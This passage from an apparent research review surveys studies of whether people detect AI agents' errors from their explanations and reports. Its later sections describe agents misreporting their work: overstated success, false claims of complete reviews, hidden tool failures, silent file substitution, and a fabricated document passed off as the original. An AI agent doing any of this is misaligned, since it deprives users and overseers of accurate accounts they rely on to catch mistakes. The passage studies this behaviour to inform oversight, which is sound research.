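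Feeling knowledgeable about a topic didn't protect people from being misled. In the earlier version of Danry and colleagues' paper, participants who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own expertise highly were not significantly better than others at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Both studies relied on self-ratings, so neither shows how real specialists would do.

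### An experiment in which explanations didn't raise confidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. The control group's text only restated the verdict and the percentage. Participants then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and rated their confidence in that decision.

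Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 in the control group, 5.70 with explanations of the verdict and 5.78 with explanations of the AI's certainty (*p* = 0.652). Explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict either, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one, though neither explanation group was more confident on average than the control group.

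The difference from Kim and colleagues' results may come partly from what the control groups saw. Kim and colleagues compared an explanation with a single bare sentence, whereas Warren and colleagues' control group already had a certainty score and the evidence. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that this matters. With links, the increase in confidence from an explanation fell from 0.71 to 0.33 points when Theta was right, and from 0.55 to 0.18 when it was wrong. The effect might shrink further when people can read the evidence without leaving the page, as Warren and colleagues' participants could. About 64% of them opened both documents for every claim.

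The three studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the AI's answer was to be right, and Kim and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their own answers. Warren and colleagues asked people how confident they were in a decision, which could be to do more research. Someone who thought the AI was probably wrong could be very confident in deciding to do more research, so a rating of 5.8 in that study doesn't mean the person trusted the AI.

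Another difference is that Kim and colleagues showed each participant every kind of display, while Warren and colleagues showed each participant only one. A bare answer may seem especially thin to someone who has just read a full explanation.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Access to evidence and the wording of the question seem more likely causes than chance. If access to evidence is the cause, a rationale should inflate confidence most when a researcher reads it in a chat window with nothing else to look at, and least when the results are open beside it.

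In Warren and colleagues' study, people read less when they had explanations. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People with explanations became just as confident after looking at less evidence. This did no measurable harm in that task, where the explanations quoted or summarised the documents. Reading less would be riskier if a rationale left out something important.

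### The feeling of understanding

A person can be confident that an answer is right without claiming to understand why. People also overestimate their understanding, a tendency that Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*.

The participants first rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. They then wrote a detailed, step-by-step account of how some of these devices work, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required this knowledge, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both how much they had known before reading it and how much they knew afterwards.

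People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Their ratings rose after they read the expert's text, so the exercise hadn't simply made them more modest about everything. Rozenblit and Keil found little or no such fall for the capitals of countries, the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. They suggest that people can easily check whether they remember a capital, but seldom have to explain a mechanism in full and so rarely discover the gaps in their understanding. People were also more overconfident about devices with more of their parts visible. They seemed to mistake what they could work out by looking at the object for something they already knew.

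A rationale might produce the same illusion by showing only a few steps of the agent's work. This is an argument by analogy, because nobody in these experiments read AI-written text. Some related evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' interviews with 16 people who used ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations, at least in part, as accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view.

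Messeri and Crockett (2024) extend the idea to science as a whole in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They argue that scientists who rely on AI to search the literature, analyse data or stand in for human participants may treat its knowledge as their own, much as people do with knowledge held by others in their community. Scientists may then think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test, or believe that an AI is objective when it reflects the viewpoints of its data and developers.

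Studies have measured both the fall in self-rated understanding of devices and readers' excess confidence in AI answers. The claim that AI gives working scientists the same illusion, and that science could produce more while understanding less, is an argument that draws on such results. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure could test part of it. Researchers could read an agent's rationale and rate how well they understood its choices. They would then explain those choices without the text, predict what the agent would do in a similar project, and rate themselves again. If their ratings fell and their predictions were wrong, that would be direct evidence of the illusion.

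### Whether explanations teach

An explanation could mislead someone about one answer and still teach them enough to judge later ones. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then tested them without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises the result as a 17% reduction in scores for the AI group (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010), with no significant time saving.

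Cohen's *d*, like Hedges' *g*, measures the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. If scores followed a normal distribution, a value of 0.738 would mean that a randomly chosen person from the AI group had about a 70% chance of scoring below a randomly chosen person from the other group. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

In the AI group, developers who delegated the work to AI scored lowest, while those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). The paper applies the 17% reduction to those who delegated, but the figure comes from the randomised comparison between everyone assigned to use AI and everyone assigned to work without it.

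Only the randomised comparison shows that access to AI caused the lower scores. Participants decided for themselves whether to delegate or ask questions, and those who asked may have been more curious or more skilled from the start. Their better scores fit the idea that explanations can teach people who seek them out, but don't establish it. A researcher reading an agent's rationale after the work is finished is also in a different position from a developer asking questions during the work.

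Melumad and Yun (2025) come closer to that situation in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*. They had people learn about a topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI's summary or ordinary web links, and then write advice for someone else. People who read the summary wrote sparser and less original advice, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. This happened even when the summary and the web pages contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn less deeply from a summary because they don't have to find and combine the information themselves.

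Participants also reported learning less from the summaries, even when these included live web links. They seem to have noticed that their knowledge was shallower, whereas an illusion of understanding would predict the opposite. People may therefore be too confident that an AI's summary is correct while realising that they haven't learned much from it.

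## Do people find an agent's mistakes by reading its account of the work?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI gave a single answer with a short explanation. An agent may take dozens of steps to reach a result, and a mistake in any of them can make the result wrong. A reviewer has to find that step, often by reading the agent's own account. Researchers have recently watched people try to do this with agents that browse the web or write code.

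### What reviewers missed in a step-by-step account

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, handles files and runs code. As it works, Magentic-UI lists the steps of its plan, describes each action and summarises each group of actions. It also saves screenshots, so a reviewer can compare its text with what was on the page. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

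The first study tested this ordinary display. Participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The tasks were to order a pizza, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. In the completed attempts, participants and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium comparisons wrong.

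In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read and believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

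Nine of the 12 participants found the plans, text and screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to understand. Several looked mainly at the final answer, and some examined the steps only if the answer seemed unlikely. People who check this way would notice an absurd total but not a believable one that includes a guessed price. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have caught even fewer mistakes without the agent's account.

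### Three ways to summarise the same work

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays, which they made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary justified the answer in prose, with links from phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, such as a train fare being for a Friday, and the agent's assumptions, such as a museum member not wanting to bring guests.

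Participants reviewed three finished tasks with each display, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. They could also open the agent's full account. They judged each answer right or wrong, or replied that they didn't have enough information. The researchers counted that last reply as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time on wrong outputs |
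|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have done worst because its tasks contained subtler mistakes. On wrong outputs, the best and worst displays differed by six judgments. People also spent the most time with the specification, which may explain some of its advantage.

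Participants' written reasons for their decisions help explain the mistakes. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct. They took a sensible method as evidence that the agent had carried out each step correctly.

The aquarium task shows why this inference fails. It is sound to look up the prices, multiply the daily tickets by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. But an agent that guesses the child's price follows the same method as one that finds it, so a flowchart of the main steps could look the same for both.

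Looking at the process helped people find some mistakes. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. A summary of the process can therefore reveal a missing step, but it is less useful for spotting a step the agent carried out badly. Participants also struggled when a display showed too little of the process. They went back to the agent's full account eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary.

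Four participants accepted wrong answers partly because seeing supporting material in the display reassured them, though some hadn't looked through all of it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources also raised participants' confidence, even though most never clicked one.

### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The third study was a controlled comparison of two displays, with 12 new participants. One display showed the agent's ordinary account. The other added a list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Participants reviewed four finished tasks with each display, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task. The researchers balanced the tasks and the order of the displays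 across participants. They had not balanced the tasks in the second study.

| Measure | Ordinary account | With requirements and assumptions | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when they accepted a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
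| Confidence (1 to 7) when they accepted a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

With so few participants, the estimates are very uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for time saved includes zero. The interval for confidence in wrongly accepted outputs only just excludes zero, and the paper made several comparisons, so a larger study would need to confirm this effect.

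The reported averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display. The two additional correct judgments with the new display were on right outputs that people had rejected with the ordinary account. Accuracy therefore rose slightly, but people did not find more errors.

With the ordinary account, people were 1.41 points more confident when they accepted a right output than when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, this difference disappeared. If the result holds up, reviewers using the new display would lose a useful warning, because they would feel as confident accepting a wrong output as a right one.

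The ticks may have contributed to this. When the agent wrongly claimed in its account to have met a requirement, the researchers still ticked it, so the list organised the agent's claims without testing them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the visible ticks may have raised confidence. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

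Accuracy may have been similar with both displays because many participants used the browser to do the tasks themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so a good display might make more difference outside the laboratory. People would also be less likely to check the display's ticks there, so the ticks might mislead them more.

### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent by planting defects in its work and measuring how often people resolved them. The study did not vary the agent's rationale, so it can't show whether a different explanation would have helped.

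Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks with the agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a silent defect, meaning one that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in each solution.

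Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

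Most of the people who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests. In 23 cases, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own solution. In 40 cases, participants looked into a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, participants didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. They resolved the defect in the other 26 cases, and resolved two more defects in other ways.

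One task shows how specific a check had to be. The agent was supposed to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but a participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Nine of 12 people resolved this defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in another task that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

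Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

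A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between (*p* = 0.046). Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

Participants also saw their results after the first three tasks. They resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before but were more likely to recognise a defect. Practice may account for some of this improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

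In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) did vary the explanations. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that should hold when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit. These explanations described what a piece of code was meant to do, not why an agent had chosen it, so the result is only indirect evidence about rationales.

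### How developers check agents at work

Outside experiments, nobody tells developers to look for mistakes, and they usually have other work to do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Most never actively followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. They usually reviewed the result afterwards and used four shortcuts to save time.

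Several developers judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming that if the plan looked good, the work was good too. The same inference misled participants in the web experiments. It is risky because agents can depart from their plans, or make mistakes while following a good one.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, every silent defect passed the supplied tests, so anyone who took this shortcut would have missed them all. Some of the developers interviewed recognised that the shortcut works only if the tests are good. One argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code.

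A third shortcut was to glance over outputs, rationales and summaries of changes. One developer compared the agent's final summary with its earlier reasoning and its changes to see whether "it did the right thing based on what it said". This can catch an agent that departs from its stated intention, but not one whose intention was wrong from the start, because its summary and its work will agree.

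Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject, so they relied more on its account when they were less able to judge it. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

The interviews are self-reports, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the authors. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to how much work agents produce. Some developers were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Huang (2025) similarly reports in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* that experienced developers keep control of agents by steering them and editing what they produce.

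Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers paid close attention while the agent was planning. Three went back and read the conversation carefully, and the fourth skimmed it. Their attention dropped when the agent started to write and run code, filling the screen with text. Two looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that gave the paper its title.

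Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. Failing to understand the first function matters more than forgetting the number, which a developer can look up, because errors are harder to spot in code you don't understand. But Catalan and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so this small study shows declining attention rather than missed mistakes.

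Larger surveys suggest that developers know about the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents generate, and 51% of 201 found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. When reviewing agents' code, 53% of respondents focused on understanding the approach behind the changes. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common worry, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

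These developers recognise the danger in general but may not notice it in a particular case. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar gap in interviews with 12 regular AI users before their main experiment. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

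### From web pages and code to research

A brief search found no experiment in which working researchers judged research choices with and without AI-written rationales. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers, some proposed by AI, for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. They did not judge an agent's reasons for a decision it had made.

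The closest evidence is a pair of expert reviews in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Two research-paper authors reviewed two papers that AI agents had produced, scoring them from 1 to 6 as a conference reviewer would, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1. One reviewer called the choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had made them after seeing the results. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

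These reviewers found serious faults by reading what the agents had written. But they were unusually well prepared, because they had written the papers used for comparison, and they reviewed the agents' papers in depth. The faults were obvious to them, and the agents' prose was too dense to be persuasive. The reviews don't show whether a researcher supervising several other agents would notice a subtler mistake in a clear, confident account.

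*Into the Unknown* (2026) gives another example of an expert finding a rationale inadequate. An AI-written paper had a "Design Rationale" section that compared its method with earlier ones. An automated judge was highly confident that the comparisons were substantive. The expert agreed that the paper made comparisons but disputed that they explained why the method took its particular form. Researchers need to make this kind of judgment about rationales, but one case can't show how often they get it right.

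Researchers may well do better than the participants in the web and coding studies, because they often know the subject and their reputations depend on the results. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Better programmers also found more defects in that study, although researchers may lose this advantage outside their own specialty.

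Research is also harder to check because many of its choices have no single right answer. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. A research project involves many such decisions, and *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that the final result alone doesn't show which of them were appropriate.

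Agents may also be better at writing up research than at designing it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scored how closely AI systems' work matched human researchers' work. The average score was 0.36 for designing an experiment from a given idea and 0.65 for writing a paper from given findings. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and a design that differs from the human one isn't necessarily worse. But if the write-up is more convincing than the choices behind it, readers who judge the work by the write-up will tend to overrate it.

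Mistakes were also unusually common in the experiments. At least half of the outputs were wrong in the second and third web studies, and four of the six coding solutions had defects. People have less reason to check an agent that is usually right. If their attention fades after a success as quickly as the small comparison in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests, they may catch a smaller share of mistakes in everyday research than in the laboratory.

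The habit of trusting a reasonable process probably carries over to some research mistakes more than others. Suppose an agent reports that it trained a model on one set of data and tested it on another, which is good practice. If it accidentally left copies of the test examples in the training data, the result would be too good, but the description would read the same. A researcher could not find this mistake by judging the described method.

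If an agent chose an unsuitable benchmark, the mistake would be in the method, and a researcher who knew the field might catch it from the agent's account. Reading the account therefore seems more likely to reveal bad choices than badly executed steps, provided the account mentions the choice.

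## How much of what an agent did appears in its own report?

Several groups have compared agents' reports with logs of what the agents did to find out what the reports leave out or get wrong. Most of this work is on coding agents, because many developers have published their sessions with them.

### Three records of the same work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans, logs and reports. Prose is hard to compare directly with commands, so they sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading a file, writing a file and running a command.

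Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of what the agent did. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. The reader was a language model, which listed the types of action that the report implied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored each list against the log:

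F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions on the list + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.202, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log. This is generous, because if every action on a list had really happened, a score of 0.2 would mean the model had recovered one action in nine. The model also got credit for listing a file edit without having to identify which file the agent had edited.

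Some omission is unavoidable, because a report that described all 59 actions would be about as long as the log. The scoring also limits how well a short report can do, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%, and a report that correctly listed four actions would have an F1 score of only 8/63, or 0.13. A claim such as "I read all the configuration files" would count once even if the agent had opened 20 files.

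The two scores therefore mainly measure how short the reports are, and provide little evidence about whether the missing actions mattered. A researcher rarely needs to know every file an agent opened, but would want to know that it had run 12 experiments and reported only one.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) comes closer to measuring what readers lose by comparing how accurately a reader can answer questions about the state of a task from the agent's report and from the full record. For the two agents whose average lengths it gives, the report was less than 2% as long as the record. For every agent tested, information missing from the report accounted for more of the difference in accuracy than any other cause, including misleading statements and details the reader overlooked.

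A sparse report is a very weak sign that an agent's work needs correcting. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

About 63% of the claims in the reports described actions, and 32% described outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. Readers often care most about outcomes, but a list of actions may not confirm them. In one session, the agent wrote that all tests passed, although the log showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them.

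### Do reports drift back toward the plan?

Agents often depart from their plans, abandoning an average of 28% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the report then follows what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They used the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in two records in the same order, with or without other steps in between:

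Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / steps in the plan

Repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / steps in the report

Divergence is 0 when the agent carries out every planned step in order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits both and stops. It then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Both steps in the report appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5.

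In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (Spearman correlation 0.548, where 1 means the two always rise together). When agents departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any series of steps in the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. Sessions with high divergence are better evidence, because their reports could have matched the log but usually didn't.

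How the researchers classified actions may also have contributed. They classified plans and reports by their wording, but logged actions by the tool or command the agent used. If the rules misclassified a phrase that appeared in both the plan and the report, the two would look alike, and both would seem to differ from the log. The finding is therefore suggestive, and it doesn't show why an agent's report would follow its plan. An agent might be summarising from the plan because it is a convenient outline.

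If the drift is real, it weakens one of the shortcuts that developers described in interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, which is to compare an agent's final summary with its stated intentions. The two would agree even in some sessions where the agent did something else.

### A check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported. They used simple rules to match claims to the log where they could, and asked a language model to judge the rest. To test the model, they judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

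The model labeled 66 of the 99 claims as supported, but the hand check found support for only 36. The two agreed on 55 claims, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 44 disagreements, 37 were claims that the model accepted and the hand check rejected.

This failure rules out using the study to estimate how often agents' reports are wrong. The model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure. The hand-checked sample doesn't provide an estimate either, because they chose it to cover the model's different verdicts rather than to represent all claims. The omission result is less affected, because a judge that credits agents too readily would understate how much their reports leave out.

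### How often reports contain unsupported claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one author manually compared 435 reports with the conversations and logs that preceded them, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

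The annotators didn't count a claim as unsupported just because the agent hadn't tested it, and they left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing. Some of the other 273 reports may therefore contain errors that the annotators couldn't confirm. Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all coding sessions.

The figure is also a share of reports rather than claims. When the researchers tested an automatic detector on these reports, each had an average of nearly six claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the records, so a report with one false claim may still be mostly accurate.

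Yang and colleagues examined what kinds of claims go wrong, using a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share of admitted claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% (235) | The agent wrote "Done" after sending finished work to the wrong place |
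| Misreported observations | 13.3% (45) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% (42) | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% (28) | The agent called a new version healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

In one case of overstated success, a user's server was failing because some database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user challenged the claim, and found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

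The agent had made the edit it described, but its claim about what the edit achieved was false. A user who checked only the list of changed files would have found nothing wrong. A research agent could make the same mistake by adding code to remove duplicate examples from a dataset and reporting that none remained, without checking that the code had removed any.

Other agents relied on a check that was easier than the real task. One tested a plugin against a stand-in for the software it was meant to work with, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user next tried it.

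Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all inaccurate claims than of the admitted ones, because users soon notice when a supposedly finished feature doesn't work but are less likely to notice that a successful check was run on an older version.

Dealing with these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. These times include the agent's responses, actions and waiting, but not the gaps before the user's next message, so they don't measure how much work the user had to do.

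### How independent the evidence is

The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich both used sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection from developers who work in open repositories and chose to install logging software. The studies measure different things, but both draw on this group of early adopters and probably share many of the same sessions. Anything unusual about these developers could affect both sets of results, so neither study is independent confirmation of the other.

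*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a wider set of 20,574 sessions, about 72% of them from another source. It isn't fully independent either, because it includes SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their admitted cases through its annotations.

Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes of misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. The agent inaccurately reported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. This was the third most common problem, after breaking a developer's explicit instructions (38.3%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27.0%).

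Agents rarely corrected themselves. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent resolved 91.5% only after the developer had objected and 3.0% on its own. The study included an episode only if the developer had objected or made a correction, which exaggerates this contrast and excludes every false report that a developer believed.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less common per user message, while inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of it. Agents may not have misreported more often, since the share would also grow if other problems declined faster. Tang and colleagues studied code editors and command-line tools, and the increase in share was not statistically significant within either. Inaccurate reporting made up a larger share of the problems in command-line sessions than in editor sessions, and command-line sessions became more common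 over the period, which may explain part of the overall trend.

### A test with newer models

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on SWE-chat. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were short enough for every model to read in full.

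The researchers used the log to see which files an agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%.

In 152 of those incomplete runs (20%), the agent said it had not covered everything. It did not mention the gap in 213 (28%) and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 (53%). Every model gave a misleading account in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were more honest about incomplete work.

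Brevity doesn't excuse these omissions, because the instructions asked the agent to explain how it had decided what to review, and one sentence would have disclosed the gap. A report may still give readers what they need if it omits most of the agent's 59 actions, but not if it omits that the agent skipped some of the files.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but anyone reading their reports would know the work needed further checking.

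Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they had to divide the work among subagents, which are other agents they direct. In this experiment on six models, agents were more likely to open every file when delegating. But when a review was still incomplete, the account was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the tasks mainly by trying them on a Claude Opus model. Another language model classified the wording of the reports, but measuring which files an agent had opened required no such judgment.

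### When the agent can't do the task

An agent that claims to have read every file may have lost track of what it read. Other experiments give agents a task they can't complete as asked and check whether the agents report the obstacle.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al.) tested 11 models on 200 such tasks in December 2025. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken. In others, the file didn't contain the answer, or the document the agent was supposed to download didn't exist.

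When agents couldn't open a file, they didn't report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. If a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder, they used it without disclosing the substitution 53.6% of the time. Asked to download a document that didn't exist, they wrote one themselves and passed it off as the original in 45% of cases. Rates on this last task ranged from 0% for GPT-5, which labelled its invented files as synthetic, to 70% for a version of DeepSeek-v3.1.

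In three models that often hid failures, telling the agent not to guess and to report any problems reduced the concealment rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. Concealment also fell when the agent no longer had to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Some agents may have hidden a failure partly because the format left no room to report it.

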